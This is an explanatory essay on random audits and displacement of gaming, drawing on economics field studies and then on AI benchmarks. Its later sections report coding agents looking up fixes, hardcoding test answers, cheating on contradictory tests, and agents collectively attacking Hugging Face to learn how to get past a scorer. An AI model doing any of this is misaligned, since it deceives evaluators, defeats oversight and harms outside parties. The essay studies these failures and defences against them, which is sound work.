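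Patel also documents a program that takes someone else's shared adapter, adds a little random noise to each of its 12,010 arrays of weights and repackages it as a new submission. The copy is different but should perform almost as well as the original. Patel didn't measure the program's effect on the leaderboard, so we don't know whether it worked. Such copies could also make it easier to get extra feedback through multiple accounts.

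But sharing also spread real improvements. Patel's best private score, 86 per cent, came from an adapter based partly on another competitor's published recipe. That adapter scored only 84.4 per cent on the public test. A reference adapter scored 85.6 per cent on the public test but 83.2 per cent on the private one. Patel attributes the reference adapter's drop to overfitting, but the public test had only a few hundred puzzles, so chance alone would typically move a score by about 2 points.

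One contest is weak evidence about commercial AI developers, who have good reasons not to tell their rivals what they have learned about a private test. But a contractor that writes training tasks for several developers could combine what they know, as an accountant does with clients' audits. If five developers had each worked out a random fifth of a benchmark's hidden criteria, a contractor who worked for all five could expect to know about 67 per cent of them. A benchmark owner deciding when to replace the criteria should therefore count all the results that reach the same contractor, not just those that reach each developer.

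## Real compliance or gaming moved elsewhere

People who face a check they can't predict may start doing the work properly, or they may move their gaming to somewhere the check doesn't reach. Economists and criminologists call this displacement. Suppose hygiene inspectors begin checking the fridges in a restaurant's kitchen on random weekdays. The owner has at least four ways to go on cutting corners:

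- Time: serve the old meat at weekends.
- Place: keep it in a second kitchen that the inspectors don't know about.
- Type of behaviour: keep the fridges spotless and stop cleaning the ovens.
- Concealment: leave the old meat in the fridge and change the labels.

Adding weekends to the draw would stop the owner from waiting until Saturday, but it would do nothing about the second kitchen, the ovens or the labels. For random checks to produce real compliance rather than displacement, four conditions need to hold:

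1. The checks cover every kind of gaming open to the measured party.
2. Honest work remains affordable.
3. The inspectors find the violations they are looking for.
4. Someone enforces the penalty.

### Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) is one of the most careful attempts to measure displacement. It covered 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before building began that government auditors would definitely examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

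Engineers later dug holes in the roads to measure how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Olken combined these measurements with local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, and compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Nobody had told the villagers to expect this survey. On average, 27.7 per cent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit and 19.2 per cent in villages that expected one (p = 0.058). One of Olken's three ways of estimating the effect gives a fall of only 4.8 percentage points, but all three give about 9 points when the estimate includes the walls and drains built alongside the roads.

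The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Overall, only 30 per cent of households had such work. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, partly because other well-connected villagers didn't gain jobs in the same way, but calls the evidence suggestive.

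A higher chance of an audit couldn't have removed the remaining theft, because the audit was already certain. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, which isn't enough to convict anyone. Random audits of the same kind would have had the same weaknesses.

### Gaming on another line or another road

A company's taxable profit is its revenue minus its costs, so if the tax authority checks only revenue, the company can still lower its tax by overstating its costs. Ecuador's authority could estimate a company's revenue from what its customers reported buying, much as Denmark's could check wages. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices from 2011 and 2012 in which the authority asked firms that seemed to have left out revenue to correct their returns.

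Only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms did so. When the notice stated the revenue the authority had calculated, firms that revised their revenue raised it by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. On these averages, a firm with a gap of $100,000 would add $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax.

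The notices concerned years that were already over, so the firms changed only what they reported. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since firms that want to look small have a reason to leave out real costs too. But firms most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

The first round of notices didn't reveal the authority's figure, and firms then raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents for every dollar of the gap between that figure and what they had reported. Withholding the figure evidently didn't make them report everything, although notices with and without it covered different tax years and the authority didn't choose at random which firms would see it.

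Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan faced a similar problem with drunk drivers, who could avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 223 police stations, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024). Some stations kept their evening checkpoints on the road where the police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved them among three roads on random days, and a comparison group ran no campaign.

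During the campaign and the three months after it, night-time accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent in areas with moving checkpoints, although the evidence for the fall in deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could have been chance. (The paper's abstract credits moving checkpoints with reductions of 17 and 25 per cent, but its results section gives these as averages for both kinds.)

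A police force that counted only arrests would have overestimated how well the fixed checkpoints worked. Officers there caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks went by, but accidents in the area hardly fell, probably because drivers had found other routes.

It is less clear which routes drunk drivers took. At the end of the campaign, police held one checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. They caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas where earlier checkpoints had moved between roads, and 32 per cent fewer where all earlier checkpoints had been on one other road. Drivers who had met the police on that other road may have expected to find them on the second-best road as well. Only 109 police stations carried out this check.

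Some drivers may have started drinking earlier in the day instead. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research centre that helped to fund the study, reports that daylight accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent in areas with moving checkpoints. The rise was not statistically significant, but if real it would offset most of the fall in night accidents, because three-quarters of accidents happen by day. A typical station in the comparison group would record about 120 accidents over 1,000 days, 30 of them at night. Cutting night accidents by 35 per cent would prevent 10 or 11, and a 10 per cent rise by day would add 9. The campaign would probably still have saved lives, because an accident at night causes about twice as many deaths on average.

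Moving the checkpoints isn't always the best policy. Banerjee and colleagues used the results to simulate other campaigns, and found that the best one for these drivers would last 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had known the campaign's intensity and length from the start, the best plan would have been 20 days with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the favourite road.

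### Audits that discourage the honest choice

Checks can make honest work harder. Public agencies in Chile can buy goods through an open auction or directly from a supplier they choose. While the government was encouraging auctions because they are more transparent, its audit office, the Comptroller, began using a secret score to help choose which agencies to audit. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) compared agencies just above and just below the score's cutoffs in 2011 and 2012. The two groups should have been similar, except that the Comptroller audited 16 to 19 percentage points more of those above the cutoffs.

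Agencies just above the cutoffs later spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their budgets through auctions and 6 to 8 percentage points more through direct contracts. Officials justified more than half of the increase in direct contracts as emergencies, an excuse that is hard to disprove afterwards.

To find out why, the researchers had the Comptroller record every check it made in an additional set of audits, which covered 105 contracts.

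| | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found per contract | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Contracts marked for formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

An auction has more steps than buying directly from a familiar supplier, so auditors can find more mistakes in it. An official who ran an honest auction was therefore more likely to get into trouble than one who bought directly. Keeping the score secret didn't prevent this, because officials learned what the auditors looked for by being audited.

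The shift probably cost the public money. Among products the researchers could compare, prices rose by about 10 to 15 per cent for those whose purchasing methods had changed most, but these were a small part of all spending. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check a random selection of the steps in each auction, so that both purchasing methods get the same number of checks, or look harder at the reasons officials give for avoiding auctions.

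### Random inspections that find little

Extra checks can also fail when gaming doesn't move elsewhere. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate for one group of factories, and assigned the extra visits at random. The factories complied only slightly better. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution rules, but that the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters.

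The regulator had already been using its own judgement to look for the worst polluters. It inspected half of the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

Suppose 5 factories in 100 cause most of the pollution. About 5 of every 100 random inspections will reach one of those factories. If the regulator chooses where to inspect and is right only one time in five, 20 of every 100 inspections will. The regulator can still miss a dirty factory with a good reputation, and Duflo and colleagues found that its information was poor. As with tax audits, a small random sample could help to correct the regulator's judgement.

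### Penalties that nobody enforces

Nurses at government health centres in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, were often absent from work. Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, evaluated an attempt to reduce these absences. From early 2006, the local charity Seva Mandir monitored the nurses at 33 single-nurse centres every Monday. The nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. The health administration promised to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did so again.

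The researchers measured real attendance by sending people to the centres without notice. From May to October, 59 per cent of the monitored nurses were at work on Mondays, compared with 30 per cent at centres outside the scheme. The monitored nurses also came in more often than other nurses on unmonitored days, even though they knew that only Mondays counted and could have taken more time off later in the week.

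The scheme failed instead because supervisors let nurses claim more and more "exempt days" for work outside the centre, such as surveys. Absences in the official records therefore didn't rise. More of the machines also broke, and some looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Very few nurses lost any pay in the later months. From November to the following June, attendance on Mondays was 43 per cent among both monitored and unmonitored nurses, and by July 2007 the monitored nurses were coming in less often than the others. After about 18 months the scheme had no effect.

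Seva Mandir had more success with teachers when it recorded their attendance with cameras and tied their pay to it. This halved absence, and pupils got about 30 per cent more days of teaching and higher test scores, according to IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*. The charity ran those schools, so it could apply the pay rule itself, but it could only pass the nurses' records to officials who didn't want to use them.

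Those officials may have had practical reasons for being lenient. *Deal with the Devil*, another study of Indian health centres, found that officials made little use of better attendance data because they feared upsetting the staff. Staff at the monitored centres became less satisfied, and the centres found it harder to hire nurses and pharmacists. The government had in effect been tolerating absence as partial compensation for working in remote places. To enforce attendance without losing staff, it might have had to pay them more.

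Voters can sometimes impose a penalty when officials won't. The Indonesian auditors read out their findings at public meetings, and Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending went missing in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

Elections may also have helped in Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. Gerardino and colleagues cite Ferraz and Finan (2008), who found that the audits made politicians more accountable to voters, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), who found that the audits reduced corruption. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found that a higher risk of audit reduced corruption in public purchasing. These findings are encouraging for random checks, but any measure of corruption based on auditors' reports will miss corruption that has moved where auditors can't find it.

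### When partial displacement leaves a net gain

The best reply to all this is that random checks don't have to stop every kind of gaming to be worthwhile. People usually begin with the method of cheating that suits them best. If a check takes that method away, the next one will be less convenient or less profitable, and some people will give up. Those who continue may also do less damage. The net gain from a check is roughly

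B × (1 − d × h) − C,

where B is the harm the check prevents where it applies, d is the share of the gaming that moves elsewhere, h is how harmful the displaced gaming is compared with the original, and C is the cost of checking. If 60 per cent of the gaming moves but does only half as much harm, 70 per cent of the benefit remains.

The Indonesian audits probably passed this test. Each one cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken's fuller calculation gives a net benefit of about $245 per village, after including the longer life of a better-built road and counting what corrupt officials lost as a loss to society. It doesn't count the extra jobs for relatives as a cost, but unskilled labour was only about a fifth of the spending on a road, and the relatives presumably did some work for their pay. Olken also suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve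 most of the benefit for much less money.

In Ecuador, by contrast, d was about 0.96 and h was about 1, because a dollar of false costs reduces a firm's taxable profit as much as a dollar of hidden revenue. Almost none of the gain remained, though emailing the notices was presumably cheap.

Evaluators rarely know d. If gaming moves from one place to many others, the increase in each may be too small to detect, and evaluators can't count gaming that is successfully concealed. Olken found the extra jobs for relatives only because the researchers had asked households who worked on the road. Some police studies have found that crime also falls in the streets around a patrolled area, so displacement isn't inevitable, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

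Most of these studies also tested checks that weren't random. The Indonesian villages knew that an audit was certain, the nurses knew which days counted, and Ecuador's notices came from comparing records. Of the experiments described here, only those at the Rajasthan checkpoints and the Chilean fish markets directly compared predictable and unpredictable checks. The studies were also fairly short, and Olken warns that villages audited year after year might learn to bribe the auditors.

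An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring the final outcome over a wide area. The Rajasthan researchers counted accidents on every road a police station covered, so their figures include accidents caused by drunk drivers who switched to another road in the same area.

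## Whether stronger optimizers shorten the life of a secret

An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to score higher, such as a student, a company or an AI agent. A stronger optimizer could wear out a secret faster in four ways:

- It makes more submissions a day.
- It learns more from each result.
- It is better at finding leaks.
- It is better at recognising tests.

If a secret test set stays reliable for 100 submissions, it lasts about two years at one submission a week and under two hours at one a minute. The evaluator can limit the rate by accepting only one submission a week from each developer, however fast the developer works.

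There is also a limit to how much any optimizer can learn from a score. An optimizer that changes one answer at a time can find the key to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions in 1,000 submissions. A stronger one could use fewer by changing many answers at once and combining the results. But each score has only 1,001 possible values, so m submissions can distinguish at most 1,001^m answer keys, and there are 2^1,000 possible keys. Even a perfect optimizer would need at least 101 submissions to be sure of the whole key. If the evaluator reported only a pass or a fail, the optimizer would need at least 1,000.

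Leaks have no such limit, because one misplaced file can reveal every answer. If each attempt has a chance q of finding the file, the chance that it stays hidden for m attempts is (1 − q)^m. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. At one attempt a week, the file has an even chance of staying hidden for 13 years. A company that runs 1,200 agents at once, with one attempt each, has a 70 per cent chance of finding it on the first day, or 97 per cent if its agents are three times as likely to find it on each attempt.

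Agents also remember what they find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three models often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

A model that can recognise tests can game them without knowing what is on them, by behaving well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

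### Coding agents that look up the answers

A model that wasn't trained on the fix for a benchmark's bug may still be able to find the fix during the test, online or in the project's version history, and copy it.

Jain's 2026 study for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI model to read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successes. When Jain then removed the version history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

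Some agents worked out that an answer must exist. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using a program already installed on the test computer, but that program was a later version without the bug. The agent recognised that it was being tested on a bug someone had already fixed, and its search for the fix led it to a leak.

Copying does not simply increase with a model's programming ability. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other model Jain tested, although it scored much lower than Opus 4.8 without access to the fixes. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Blocking the internet may also have removed some legitimate help, so some of these losses may not be due to copying.

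Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found a sharper rise, followed by a fall. They used AI judges to read the records of successful attempts and report a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an improper method that affected its grade, or was meant to. The table covers SWE-bench Pro tasks and counts a task if any successful attempt at it was a violation.

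| Developer | Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

Fable 5.1 passed fewer of the tasks than Fable 5, but this explains little of the fall in copying. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 still had a copying rate of 67 per cent. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to the internet and version histories. The strongest models in the comparison did not copy the most.

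Earlier models rarely succeeded in finding answers. In late 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, reviewed its records for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. It found three cases of GPT-5 solving a puzzle with an answer or walkthrough from the internet, one case of the older o3 doing so, and none among nine other models. But some loopholes don't require a strong optimizer. On another test, the much older GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data instead.

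People also supply answers to their agents. According to Terminal-Bench, one company stored encrypted solutions inside the agent it submitted to the leaderboard, and later apologised. This kind of cheating does not depend on the model's age.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted to know

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal an answer key.

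In the test, each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and submit a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the right codes without exploiting the flaws, so an answer key would have been little help to them. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained improperly. They hoped to learn how to get past this check from records of other runs.

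OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its code, and METR thinks the agents could have passed with the codes they already had. Uncertainty about the scorer seems to have discouraged them from submitting those codes, but it also gave them a reason to attack another company. By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, they had not found a general way around the scorer.

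About 1,200 agents shared information during the test, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would help the others learn more about the scorer. A single agent trying to maximise its own score would have had no reason to do this. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's achievements alone. Evaluators who test only one agent at a time may therefore overestimate how long a secret will last.

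METR didn't run the same test with weaker agents, so its findings don't show how much of this behaviour depended on ability. They do suggest that hiding the grading criteria can encourage strong optimizers to search hard for them.

### Random audits of the richest taxpayers

Rich taxpayers can pay for accountants, shell companies and foreign bank accounts. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) used 105,167 random IRS audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013 and found that the audits missed much of the evasion these make possible. Auditors found that people across most of the population had failed to report 4 to 5 per cent of their income, but they found only 0.6 per cent unreported among the richest 0.01 per cent.

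Random audits implied that the richest 0.01 per cent had evaded less than 0.05 per cent of the tax they owed, but targeted audits suggest that this figure is too low. In an average year, the IRS ran targeted audits on 17 per cent of the group, and the extra tax that auditors recommended came to at least 1.2 per cent of what the whole group owed.

Guyton and colleagues also looked at people who later admitted to hiding money abroad. Auditors had examined 98 of them in random audits and checked whether they had declared their foreign accounts. The auditors flagged fewer than five of the 98. They also rarely examined the businesses through which many rich people receive their income. When the IRS audited a random sample of one common type of business, it found that owners had failed to report about 20 per cent of the profits.

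Based on the random audits, the richest 1 per cent account for 11 per cent of all unreported income. Adding estimates of hidden foreign and business income raises their share to between 21 and 44 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. Suppose a scheme costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of being caught from 10 to 1 per cent, and that anyone caught pays twice the evaded tax. For someone who evades $100,000, the scheme reduces the expected payment from $20,000 to $2,000, a saving smaller than its cost. For someone who evades $2 million, it reduces the expected payment from $400,000 to $40,000, a saving much larger than its cost. More frequent audits of the same kind would make the scheme even more attractive.

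Rich taxpayers could escape detection in the IRS's random audits without knowing in advance who would be selected, because the auditors couldn't find the money. The draw remained unpredictable, so a better-kept secret would not have fixed this failure of Reach. Guyton and colleagues blame the audit procedures of the time rather than random selection, and the business audits show that random checks can find this evasion if auditors look in the right place.

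The IRS corrects for missed evasion by comparing its auditors with the most successful ones, so the correction misses foreign accounts that even the best auditors lack the information to find. Strong optimizers can also dispute what auditors find. The richest 0.01 per cent contested more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommended, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for most of the population.

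### When real work is the cheaper route

A more capable party may have less reason to game a test. In Lazear's model, secrecy works best on people who learn easily, because they can prepare for every possible question with little effort. An AI model that can write a working database in an hour may gain nothing by searching for the tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, each with visible and hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a hidden test checks both at once. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

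A gap doesn't prove gaming, since a weak model may fail to build a database without gaming the tests. But some agents did game the visible tests. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but instead produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and returned memorised answers.

Giving agents more time to revise their programs did not reliably reduce the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. A more capable model was more likely to build something that worked, but extra rounds of feedback also gave an agent more chances to fit the visible tests.

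Real work also has to be easier than cheating, not just possible. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fixes for some SWE-bench Pro tasks, and blocking access to them cut its score from 87 to 73 per cent. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32 per cent. It could therefore probably have solved about three-quarters of them, but looking up the fixes was easier.

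Greater ability doesn't keep a model from cheating when honest work can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* contains programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the rules. GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of cases on one version. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a simpler set of tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from 92 to 1 per cent.

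Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost zero, even for the strongest. It also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes.

### Limits that hold for any optimizer

A fresh random draw gives even a strong optimizer nothing to learn, provided the draw is unpredictable. If a program generates the draws from a fixed starting number, that number must stay secret, because anyone who discovers it can predict the whole series.

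The mathematical guarantees for reusing a test set hold however clever the developer is, provided the evaluator adds enough noise to the scores and stops at the permitted number of submissions. But because the limit is on submissions rather than time, a developer who submits faster reaches it sooner. The guarantees also cover only what the scores reveal, so they don't protect against an agent that finds the answers online.

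Evaluators can also use AI to replace tests faster. Suppose a test stays reliable for N submissions, developers make r submissions a day and the evaluator needs T days to write a new test. The evaluator can keep up if

T < N / r.

If AI makes both sides ten times faster, T and N/r both fall to a tenth, so neither side gains an advantage. The secret lasts fewer days, but the evaluator can still replace it in time.

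In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further by writing tests after an agent has submitted its work. An AI model reads the instructions and the submitted program to find requirements that the program may not meet. It writes a test for each suspected failure and keeps the test only if the official solution passes. A second model then checks that the test demands nothing beyond the instructions. The agent can't have memorised these tests, because they didn't exist when it did the work.

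One agent had to make a compressed file smaller, and the official test checked only the file's length. The agent cut off the end, which left a shorter file that nobody could open. A new test that tried to open the file would expose this.

Yao and colleagues applied the method to 4,487 successful attempts on five benchmarks and rejected 34.4 per cent of them. The rejected attempts included honest mistakes as well as gaming. They also tried a version that examines attempts at random and reuses each new test on other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4 per cent of the failures for 15.4 per cent of the cost.

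The evaluator still has to prevent the agent from reaching the answers, which can take several tries. Luo and colleagues repaired one task by removing the solution from the version history, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the computer. The repair seemed to work because the agent's original trick now failed, but when they let agents try the task afresh, an agent read the other copy in one of seven attempts. Stronger agents can also help evaluators by finding such leaks before the test is used.

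### Comparing strength on the same test

Few studies change the strength of the optimizer while holding the test fixed. Newer models differ from older ones in training and willingness to break rules, as well as in ability. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models.

Jain's study includes a better comparison because it ran some models at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does on a task. The table shows how many points each model gained on SWE-bench Multilingual when it could reach the answers.

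| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 5.2 | not reported |
| Medium | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| High | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Maximum | 4.3 | 9.1 | not reported |

The gains tended to be larger at the highest effort settings, but they didn't rise steadily, and differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 on low effort gained more than Opus 4.6 on maximum effort (0.3 points), although Opus 4.6 did slightly better when neither could reach the answers. Higher effort seems to increase copying somewhat, but the model's training probably matters at least as much.

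A comparison of two related DeepSeek models supports the same conclusion. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies the effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, by comparing models that differ mainly in their later training. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with more of this training, did so in 13.9 per cent. This is only one pair of models on one benchmark, but the large difference is hard to explain by model size.

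Model size may still matter to some extent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in one fixed environment began to cheat only above a certain size, once they could also reason about what a flawed grader would accept. Further training to follow instructions made models better at this reasoning, but safety training could partly stop them from acting on it.

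These studies measure how often a model uses a weakness, not how long a secret lasts. To measure how long it lasts, researchers could give weak and strong agents the same hidden test, with the same feedback and access, and count the submissions each makes before its score stops predicting its performance on new questions. They would have to repeat the experiment with a fixed number of submissions per day to separate the effect of better reasoning from that of greater speed.
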